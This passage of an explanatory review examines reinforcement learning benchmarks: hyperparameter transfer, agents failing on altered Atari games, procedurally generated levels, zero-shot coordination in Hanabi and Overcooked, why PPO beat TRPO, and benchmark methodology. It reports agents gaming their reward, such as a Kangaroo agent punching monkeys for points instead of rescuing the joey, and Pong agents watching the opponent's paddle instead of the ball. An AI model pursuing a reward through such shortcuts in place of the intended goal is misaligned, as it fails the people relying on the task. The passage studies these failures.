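Omi and colleagues measured that loss for offline learning. For each setting, they took the median of the values that had worked best on other tasks, then tested these medians on 25 new environments. Scores were scaled so that 1 matches the agent or person who produced the recorded data. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with a popular library's default settings, 0.70 with the transferred settings and 0.93 with full tuning, so about half the benefit of tuning carried over to new tasks.

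Tuning also changed which algorithm performed best in the comparison. In 92% of the cases examined, scores varied more between settings than between seeds.

### What an average over tasks can support

An average score is good evidence of how an algorithm performs across the tasks included, under the training budget and tuning that the researchers used, but it is weaker evidence about any single task. Suppose an algorithm doubles its baseline's score on six tasks and gets zero on six others. Its average equals the baseline's, but a user would want to know which group a new task belongs to. An algorithm with a high average can also do poorly on some tasks. DR.Q did well across 73 control tasks but poorly on Gym's Hopper, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note that MR.Q was the strongest method overall in continuous control but fell behind TD7 on Gym.

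A high average on a benchmark doesn't show that an algorithm is better in general, because the benchmark's tasks aren't a random sample of all the problems someone might want to solve. Adding tasks of the same kind makes the ranking more stable but not more general. Omi and colleagues found that rankings agreed poorly between datasets recorded from people, scripts and trained agents. On average, about 59% of pairs of algorithms were in the same order in two of these groups, compared with 50% expected by chance and about 63% for random groups of the same sizes.

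Results on a second suite, with the same settings and a well-tuned baseline, are therefore better evidence than results on extra tasks from the first. An explanation of why a method works also helps, because researchers can use it to predict where the method will fail. For example, MBPO's original networks should perform poorly wherever rewards are small compared with the other quantities they have to predict.

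Omi and colleagues trained a program to suggest three of the ten algorithms for a new dataset, based on properties such as episode length and the source of the data. Its suggestions included the best algorithm for 63% of datasets. Always suggesting the three algorithms with the highest averages succeeded for 47%, and picking three at random would succeed for 30%.

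## Do trained agents cope when the environment changes?

Trained agents usually don't cope well unless their training included similar changes. A DQN agent that had learned to cross the road in Freeway scored about half as much when some of the cars began to vary their speed. Agents that had learned to play the card game Hanabi together scored almost nothing when researchers paired them with agents from other training runs.

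In the experiments below, researchers test a single trained policy by training an agent, stopping its learning, and then changing the game or the agent's partners. MBPO's failure on the Control Suite was instead a failure of the learning algorithm, because researchers had trained a new agent for each task.

### Other modes of the same game

Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes and difficulty settings, and the ALE offers 414 combinations of these across 48 games. The games' designers created these variants decades ago to entertain people, not to make a learning algorithm perform well or badly.

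Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN for 50 million frames on the normal versions of four games and tested it on nine other versions of those games. For comparison, they trained new agents on each of the nine versions for the same number of frames. The table gives results for five of the nine versions, averaged over five runs.

| Change to the game | Trained on the normal version | Trained on the changed version |
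|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until the ball hits one | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move | 259 | 754 |
| Hero: play starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that trained agents cope poorly with change. Their score halved from 31.4 in normal Freeway, even though the same strategy, going up and avoiding the cars, works in both versions. The second row mostly shows that heavy traffic is hard, since repeating the single best action scores 5.0, slightly more than agents trained on that version score. The gaps in Breakout and Hero are uncertain because the retrained agents' scores varied a lot between runs.

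Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agents at intervals during training. In two of the three other versions, scores rose at first and then fell as the agents kept practising the normal game, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training and penalising large weights, both standard remedies, helped somewhat. With both, the Freeway score with varying car speeds rose from 15.8 to 20.6, but the score in the changed Breakout fell.

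The trained networks were more useful as a starting point for further training. In Freeway with heavy traffic, a network first trained with these remedies scored 25.4 after another 50 million frames of training in the new version, while a network trained from scratch scored only 7.5 after 100 million. Some of this advantage may have come from a learned tendency to move up, which brings an agent its first rewards sooner.

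### How many levels does an agent need?

An Atari game has fewer than ten versions on average, too few to show how much variety an agent needs. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CoinRun, a game that can generate as many levels as researchers want. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle.

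The agents trained with PPO on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on a new level every episode, and were then tested on levels they hadn't seen. The small network in the table is the one DQN used, and the larger one comes from an agent called IMPALA. Scores are the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels |
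|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

When trained on 100 levels, both the small and the larger network almost always succeeded on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. The larger network closed most of this gap with 4,000 training levels, while the small one needed about 16,000. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. Agents trained on 16,000 randomly generated mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and it took 64,000 mazes to nearly close the gap.

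Procgen extended this approach to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as in training. In another test, closer to ordinary Atari training, the agent always played the same levels in the same order, moving on when it completed one and starting again when it failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the levels came in a random order, almost nothing they had learned carried over.

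Agents in that test rarely got past the 20th level, so they had seen very few levels, and we would expect a large gap based on the CoinRun results. The experiment still shows why a rising Atari score can be misleading, because sticky actions disrupt a memorised sequence of moves but the agent keeps returning to nearly identical screens.

### Making the games easier

An agent may score lower in a harder version of a game because it learned the wrong thing or because the new version demands more skill. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, from 2025, tries to separate these explanations by making changes that mostly simplify the games. It introduces HackAtari, which alters the console's memory while a game is running. HackAtari can stop the cars in Freeway, remove the enemies in Kangaroo or change the colour of the player. It offers more than 224 such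 variations over at least 33 games.

The study tested agents that had trained for 200 million frames on the normal games. It also recruited people online, and the final data included 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15.

| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
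| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games they played. IMPALA was the most robust of the ordinary agents, but its score, adjusted for random play, still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15. The failures could depend on tiny details. In Freeway, PPO scored 39 when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen but only about 8 in the version that people played.

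Agents given a description of the objects on the screen, instead of raw pixels, coped well with new colours. In Boxing, a PPO agent that saw only object outlines scored 96 with both the original and the new colours, while ordinary PPO fell from 99 to −1. But in Freeway, the score of the agent with outlines fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped, so recognising the objects wasn't enough.

The table's comparison between people and agents has several limitations. The 15 changes were chosen partly because most agents did worse on them, so the results don't measure how often a random change would cause a failure. People played the changed version last, so some of their improvement may come from extra practice. They also had 15 minutes to learn the new version, whereas the agents could no longer learn. These limitations don't explain why an agent would lose a nearly perfect score when a boxer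 is recoloured.

The result in Kangaroo has a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue. The agent followed the reward and learned to punch monkeys instead of rescuing the joey, so what it had learned was no use once the monkeys were removed.

### What Pong agents were watching

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had found the best-understood shortcut a year earlier. They converted a trained Pong policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about quantities such as the distance between two objects. The tree's moves depended on the relative vertical positions of the two paddles and very little on the ball.

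This works because the computer opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The correlation between the heights of its paddle and the ball is above 99%, so an agent can find the ball by watching the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers.

To check whether ordinary neural networks did the same, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but kept it in play. The ball stayed visible, yet both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. Maps of which pixels influenced the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents had seemed to rely on the right objects.

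HackAtari's "lazy enemy" tests the shortcut another way by freezing the opponent's paddle after it returns the ball. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 60 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 100. In the normal game, the opponent would have moved to about 100 by then, and an agent that copied its height would return the ball. With the lazy enemy, the opponent stays at 60, so the same agent waits at 60 and misses.

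DQN went from winning by an average of 19 points in the normal game to losing by 15 in the changed one. IMPALA's average winning margin fell only from 9 points to 6, so agents don't all depend on the shortcut to the same degree. People lost by 15 points in the normal game and by 12 in the changed one, so the change didn't make them worse, but they played poorly in both.

Delfosse and colleagues then retrained their own agents without information about the opponent. The new agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. The earlier agents could therefore have learned to follow the ball, but training on normal Pong did not favor this.

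### New partners

A new teammate can disrupt a team as much as a new level can, because the newcomer doesn't know the conventions the others have learned. In zero-shot coordination, agents that trained separately have to work together without first practicing together.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game that has ten levers. Two players each pull a lever and earn its value only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point every time. Players from different pairs have probably settled on different levers, so their expected reward when they play together is 1/9, about 0.11. Players who have not trained together should pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

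Their method, Other-Play, makes agents learn this by training each one with a partner for whom the game's interchangeable parts have been shuffled. It maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the expected return, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Shuffling the nine equal levers makes any agreement among them useless, while the 0.9 lever always stays where it is.

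In Hanabi, players cooperate to lay down cards of five colours in order, for at most 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, the leading learning method for the game at the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with their training partners, but 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

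Other-Play, which shuffles the colours during training, raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the network to predict which cards were playable, a change unrelated to symmetry, raised it to 17.65, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. The score of 2.52 was therefore a result of one training method, not a general limit on how well agents play with unfamiliar partners.

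Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one. That ordinary agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained copies of itself, so a high score with agents from other training runs is only weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

Later methods narrowed the gap further. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports 20.52 points with familiar partners and 20.41 with unfamiliar ones in three-player Hanabi, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. Its agents traded some of their score with familiar partners for predictability. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) found that a much larger reward for varied actions during training, a standard PPO setting, could greatly improve play with unfamiliar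 partners. This approach set a new record for such play in Hanabi.

Nearly all of these tests pair agents trained by the same program with different seeds, but unfamiliar partners in practice would also come from different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested both kinds of partner for agents trained with Other-Play in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version of the program and 4.85 with partners from ten other versions. The difference is within the margin of error, which supports using the simpler same-program test, at least for this method and game.

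### When the kitchen is the problem

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) traced most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked to unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. A new partner leads the agent into situations that never came up in training, and the agent hasn't learned how to act in them. The researchers concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

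Training with many partners also doesn't prepare an agent for a new kitchen layout in Overcooked. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with a varied set of partners, and *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) reports that it worked well with people and unfamiliar agents in the game. But it was among the methods that failed on 100 new layouts in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), because each had trained on a single layout. The method that varied both partners and layouts did best.

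Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, tests agents alongside unfamiliar players. Each test combines a small two-dimensional world with a "background population" of agents that the designers trained in advance. Researchers train their own agents in that world without access to the background population. They then mix the two groups and measure the average return of their own agents only. Their agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others.

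Many of the worlds mix cooperation with competition. In one, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and agents can't pick apples while they clean. An agent that trained among reliable cleaners may do badly in a group where nobody cleans. As with the frozen prey in Simple Tag, researchers can compare their scores with each other's, but the scores depend on which players the designers chose.

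Studies also differ in how unfamiliar the partners are. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws training and test teammates from the same distribution. Its agents therefore meet new individuals of familiar kinds, much as SMACv2's agents meet new armies of familiar units.

### Was transfer ever promised?

Defenders of the standard benchmarks can reply that this is the wrong test, because the benchmarks are meant to compare learning algorithms. Researchers who report a Pong score are not claiming that the same policy would work in a modified version of the game. Similarly, a company that trains its warehouse robots as a team and only uses them with each other does not need zero-shot coordination.

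The original scores are still valid. DQN did learn 49 games with one set of settings, and HackAtari doesn't change that. QMIX's win rates also still hold for teams that train and fight together. In training, Pong agents earned the same reward for following the opponent as for following the ball, so the reward did not discourage the shortcut.

It doesn't protect claims about what the agents understood. The 2015 DQN paper says that agents must use what they learn to "generalize past experience to new situations". DQN generalizes to ball positions it hasn't seen before, but the results in Freeway and Pong are strong evidence that it doesn't generalize to slightly different versions of a game. These results also weaken any paper's claim, based on a high score or a map of important pixels, that an agent has learned the skill a person would use.

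The reply doesn't affect the results from CoinRun, Procgen and Hanabi, because their designers set out to measure transfer. It is also no defense for papers that present cooperative agents as future partners for people but test them only with the teammates they trained with.

The 2025 study's title overstates the evidence. A footnote defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to simplifications like those the study tests, and the comparison between people and agents favoured people in several ways. There is good evidence for the narrower finding that training on one version of an Atari game for 200 million frames often produces a policy that fails after a change most people would hardly notice.

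## Should research be organised around benchmark scores?

Research probably shouldn't be organised around benchmark scores, although shared benchmarks are worth keeping. Researchers have used them to expose many weak claims, but a higher score doesn't show why an algorithm works and is a poor guide to where else it will work. Most papers still rely on scores. Jordan and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 144 that weren't purely theoretical, 131 compared algorithms on benchmarks, while only 51 included an experiment on how an algorithm works.

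### The case against

Researchers usually need to show that a new algorithm beats existing ones on familiar tasks, so the choice of tasks affects which ideas look promising. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a lottery, because an algorithm can win by happening to suit the tasks that everyone uses. The paper examines seven algorithms that learn offline from recorded Atari play. On average, the ranking on a single game had a correlation of 0.49 with the overall ranking. This means that the two rankings typically put about 16 of the 21 pairs of algorithms in the same order, compared with 10 or 11 by chance.

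Some disagreement between games is useful, since one game would be enough if they all produced the same ranking of methods. The larger problem is that once a set of tasks becomes standard, reviewers ask for results on it even when it doesn't suit the research question. Established methods have years of tuning and task-specific tricks behind them, so a very different approach will probably score lower at first, which makes a small change to a leading method the safer choice for researchers.

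Researchers also learn little from the resulting scores about why a method works. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) quotes J. N. Hooker's 1995 comparison with structural engineering. If engineers learned only from competitions between complete bridges, they could run few experiments and would struggle to draw general lessons from them. In practice they also test materials in a laboratory. Castro argues that the pursuit of scores crowds out the equivalent work in reinforcement learning. Companies have applied it successfully, but he notes that most of these projects needed a team of experts, which suggests that researchers don't yet know how to transfer a method from one problem to another.

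Mannor and Tamar (2023) add in *Towards Deployable RL* that benchmarks leave out much of what a working product needs. Gym specifies the observations, actions and rewards in advance, but in many practical problems working these out is a critical part of the job. Companies also need systems that they can test, debug and maintain. Sample efficiency may matter less to them, because computing can be cheap compared with engineers' time. An agent that has mastered Breakout can also only play Breakout, whereas a network trained on the ImageNet picture benchmark is useful for other image tasks.

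Mannor and Tamar deliberately give no examples, so their essay is informed opinion, not evidence. Some policies have moved from MuJoCo simulations to physical robots, which shows that simulated tasks can have practical value. But those simulations used models of real robots, so this doesn't resolve the complaint about Hopper or Atari.

### What shared tests have exposed

Much of the best evidence against benchmark results came from people running the same benchmarks. Three researchers showed that random search could match neural-network methods on the MuJoCo tasks. Others retuned Rainbow and QMIX, and the apparent advantage of several newer algorithms disappeared. Researchers found MBPO's flaw by running it on a second standard suite. All of these critics could test a published claim without first reconstructing the task.

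Fields without shared tests have problems too. According to Dehghani and colleagues, researchers who build recommender systems often use the same data but divide it differently and report different metrics. In one case, changing the metric changed the ranking of the same methods. They warn that these inconsistencies can hold a field back while creating an illusion of progress. They also cite a study that attributed a decade of stagnation in information retrieval to comparisons with weak baselines. Standard tasks don't prevent weak baselines, as the history of QMIX shows, but they make them much easier to find.

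Small groups benefit too, since they can test an idea on Hopper without owning a robot. The competition isn't equal, though, because scores also depend on how much tuning and computing a group can afford. Mannor and Tamar suggest reporting a boxing-style "weight class" for the computing power used during development.

Benchmarks are better at refuting claims than at establishing them. If a simple method matches a complicated one on Hopper, the Hopper results can't be evidence that the added complexity is necessary. But if the complicated method wins, any difference between the two programs could be the reason.

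### Why did PPO beat TRPO?

PPO is a good test of both arguments because it succeeded on the standard benchmarks and was then used far beyond them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) compared it with tuned versions of TRPO and other methods on seven MuJoCo tasks. PPO did best on almost all of them, and it also did well on Atari games. OpenAI, which developed PPO, made it the company's default algorithm because it was easy to use and performed well.

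The main new idea in PPO was clipping. After collecting some experience, the algorithm compares the new policy with the old one using the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where A measures how much better the action a turned out than expected, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.36, and raising it further brings no benefit. TRPO also limits how far the policy can move, but with a more expensive calculation.

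Many researchers believed that clipping explained PPO's lead over TRPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling rewards and observations and lowering the learning rate during training. Comparing PPO with TRPO changes both the algorithm and the additions, so they removed the additions from PPO and gave TRPO similar ones. They trained at least 80 agents for each average return in the table.

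| Task | TRPO | TRPO with additions | PPO without additions | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

A leaderboard would contain only the TRPO and PPO columns, and on Hopper it would show PPO ahead by 470 points. The other two columns make it possible to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the additions. Switching from TRPO to PPO gains 99 points without the additions and 47 with them, while the additions gain 423 points for TRPO and 371 for PPO. Most of PPO's lead on Hopper therefore comes from additions that could have gone into either program.

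On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beats PPO by 224 points, which reverses the original ranking. On Walker2d, the additions help PPO about twice as much as they help TRPO, so their effect depends on the algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are held constant. This conclusion is too strong for Walker2d and Humanoid, where the 95% intervals for PPO and the improved TRPO don't overlap. The comparison may also favour TRPO slightly, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for TRPO's best combination of additions but gave PPO the standard set.

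They also removed clipping and searched again for the best additions. This version scored higher on all three tasks than PPO with clipping but no additions. Clipping also doesn't strictly enforce its limit. Each update starts from the old policy, where every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, which can overshoot. On Humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit.

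In StarCraft battles, by contrast, independent PPO without clipping did poorly on every map tested. The MuJoCo result is therefore good evidence about why PPO beat TRPO on those tasks, but it doesn't show that clipping is useless. The MuJoCo experiment also took a lot of computation. Testing four versions on three tasks with 80 agents each required at least 960 training runs, not counting the search for good settings.

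### From Hopper to language models

PPO is best known for training language models on human judgments, where each token the model writes is an action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that PPO became the dominant method in early large systems because it could learn from a reward based on those judgments while keeping the policy from drifting too far.

The benchmarks helped by giving researchers a reason to adopt PPO and many chances to find errors in its code. They also selected for an algorithm that was stable and fairly easy to tune. It is harder to argue that they identified the best algorithm for language models. OpenAI, which used PPO by default, trained some of the first large language models on human feedback, so familiarity may explain much of the decision to use PPO for them.

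Later results suggest that the ranking on the old tasks is a poor guide. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method that had scored far below TRPO on Hopper in 2016, consistently beat PPO at training language models, with win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher depending on the model and dataset. PPO uses a critic to estimate the value of unfinished responses, which reduces noise but introduces bias. The paper argues that the critic is unnecessary for a model that has already learned to write, and that the algorithm can treat a whole response as a single action.

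Several newer methods drop the critic but keep some form of clipping. *AEM* (2026) describes the best known of them, GRPO, as a version of PPO without the critic, which avoids running another large network. GRPO samples several answers to the same question from the model and compares their rewards. Suppose one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7 and the others get −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to give the correct answer.

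*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) describes the changes made since then. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token, which reduces noise. DAPO sets different limits on upward and downward changes and samples answers differently. According to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 models used GSPO, while ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed DAPO. As evidence for DAPO, the survey cites a score of 50 on a 2024 mathematics competition, reached in half the training steps of earlier methods. The algorithms replacing PPO are thus also judged by benchmark scores, but on tasks much closer to their intended use.

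### Challenge problems and benchmarks

Patterson and colleagues think much of the trouble comes from using the same tasks as both challenge problems and benchmarks. A challenge problem is one that nobody knows how to solve well, so a single convincing success shows that something is possible, even without a careful comparison. Atari was a challenge problem when DQN first learned to play it. A benchmark, in their sense, is a task on which researchers already know what good performance looks like, so a poor result points to a fault in a new algorithm.

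An easy task can remain useful for decades. Mountain Car, which dates from 1990, still exposes a weakness in DQN. A simple learner with hand-designed features finds a good policy in about a dozen episodes, while DQN learns more slowly, ends up with a worse policy and is less stable.

The difficult period is in between, when agents have improved from terrible to mediocre and reviewers expect every new method to do a little better. Patterson and colleagues recommend treating such tasks as benchmarks sooner. A new method would then need to perform acceptably on them and clearly help in at least one setting, with an explanation of why, but it wouldn't have to beat the highest published score.

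Castro defends the ALE in a similar way. He accepts that it may have outlived its usefulness if the only goal is to play Atari well, but argues that it is still a good scientific instrument. Reinforcement learning researchers didn't design the games, so they couldn't shape the rules to suit their algorithms. Reviewers also know the games well, which helps them judge new results.

Researchers can also change one feature of a game and keep the rest, as in the experiment that hid the opponent's paddle in Pong. Some versions hide parts of the screen to test memory, and others give the agent a list of objects instead of pixels. The Continuous ALE replaces the fixed joystick positions with continuous control, so researchers can compare the two kinds of action in the same game.

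Castro argues that language models haven't made video games irrelevant, because language models themselves grew out of decades of research with other aims. This is a good argument for variety in research, but it doesn't show that lessons from Atari will carry over to language models. PPO's history suggests that only some will.

### What the alternatives cost

Critics have proposed several ways to learn more from experiments, and each has a price.

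| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | Evidence about why a method works | The explanation may fail on larger tasks |
| Diagnostic environments | A test of one difficulty at a time | Real tasks combine several difficulties |
| Separate games for tuning and testing | Scores on games that didn't influence the settings | Fewer games for each purpose |
| Per-game analysis | Evidence about where a method helps | More runs of each game |
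| Harder suites | Room for improvement | New baselines and possible design errors |

A controlled experiment can be smaller than the one on PPO. Jordan and colleagues compared ways of exploring a small grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. One method gave the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. Another started episodes in places the agent had rarely visited. They tested whether these methods improved the policy everywhere or only along the agent's usual route.

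The grid was small enough to calculate the best achievable return from every square, so the researchers could measure how far each agent fell short from each one. Starting in rarely visited squares improved the policy over a larger area. A score from the usual starting point couldn't have shown this, because an agent can follow one good route and still perform poorly elsewhere. Surprisingly, no method came close to the best policy everywhere, which raised a new research question. Counting visits is easy in a grid but hard on an Atari screen, so the researchers recommend using benchmarks afterwards to check whether an idea still works on larger problems.

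Diagnostic environments make this kind of test reusable. Baird's counterexample, a classic case, has only seven states and causes a common learning rule's estimates to grow without limit. A larger collection, bsuite, isolates difficulties such as exploration, noise and scale. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, object that bsuite has only discrete actions and gives researchers limited control over the tasks.

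Their own environments have continuous actions and a known best policy. A fixed, randomly generated network determines the correct action in every state, and the reward depends on how close the agent comes:

reward = max(0, 1 − 4 × average error)

If the correct action is (0.2, 0.9) and the agent chooses (0.3, 0.8), the average error is 0.1 and the reward is 0.6. Always choosing the middle value gives an average error of about 0.25 and no reward. Researchers can change one property of the task, such as the number of actions or the reward delay, while keeping the others fixed.

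Pleiss and colleagues tried this with ten seeds per setting. PPO handled delayed rewards best, and SAC handled large numbers of observations and actions best. TD3 did very well on simple tasks, but its performance fell fastest as the tasks grew. These environments leave out abrupt changes, such as a foot hitting the floor, where the repaired MBPO still struggled. The correct action also earns the full reward in every state, so an agent never has to give up reward now to earn more later, as many real problems require.

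Tuning on some games and testing on others takes fewer resources, but it becomes less effective with repeated use, because researchers read one another's results on the test games and design their next algorithms around them. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle contests that found little harm from reusing test data in this way. That finding is only weakly reassuring for reinforcement learning, because agents usually train on the same game that produces their score.

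Castro also recommends that researchers look at each game separately and ask whether the games that improve have something in common. This risks mistaking luck for a pattern, because with 57 games and a 5% significance threshold, about three games would appear to differ even if two algorithms were equally good.

Harder suites restore room for improvement, but Patterson and colleagues warn that good environments take years to refine. Mountain Car went through several versions before it became standard, and Gym later changed it again by limiting episodes to 200 steps. Mannor and Tamar would replace benchmarks with practical challenges that are worth solving whichever algorithm is used. These challenges need experts from the relevant field, and it is harder to tell which part of a solution mattered.

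### Has practice changed?

There are good recent examples, but they don't establish a trend. Showing one would require repeating the NeurIPS survey on newer papers.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) examines a single claim in detail, that an agent with memory does better than one without it in a suite of grid worlds. The advantage was 25 percentage points and appeared with 29 of 30 seeds. The paper also separates variation due to the seed from variation due to the choice of test maps. Measuring the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for the maps tested, but 178 if the claim is to cover new maps too. Adding test maps would help more than adding seeds.

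Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds on eight tasks to see what the extra runs would change. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Other researchers are automating the search for higher scores. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to write and improve reinforcement learning algorithms, and selects the programs that score best. The top score among many candidates is usually due partly to luck, so the researchers retested the winning programs. Scores fell slightly on seven of nine tasks.

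Mountain Car shows why the new tests mattered. A run either reaches the goal, scoring about −130, or fails and scores exactly −200. The winning program averaged −178.6 with three seeds, two of which failed, but −144.9 with ten, eight of which succeeded. The baseline failed all ten times, so the improvement is real. But new seeds can't show whether the program would do well on tasks that weren't used to select it, and an automated search can try far more candidates on the same few tasks than a person could.
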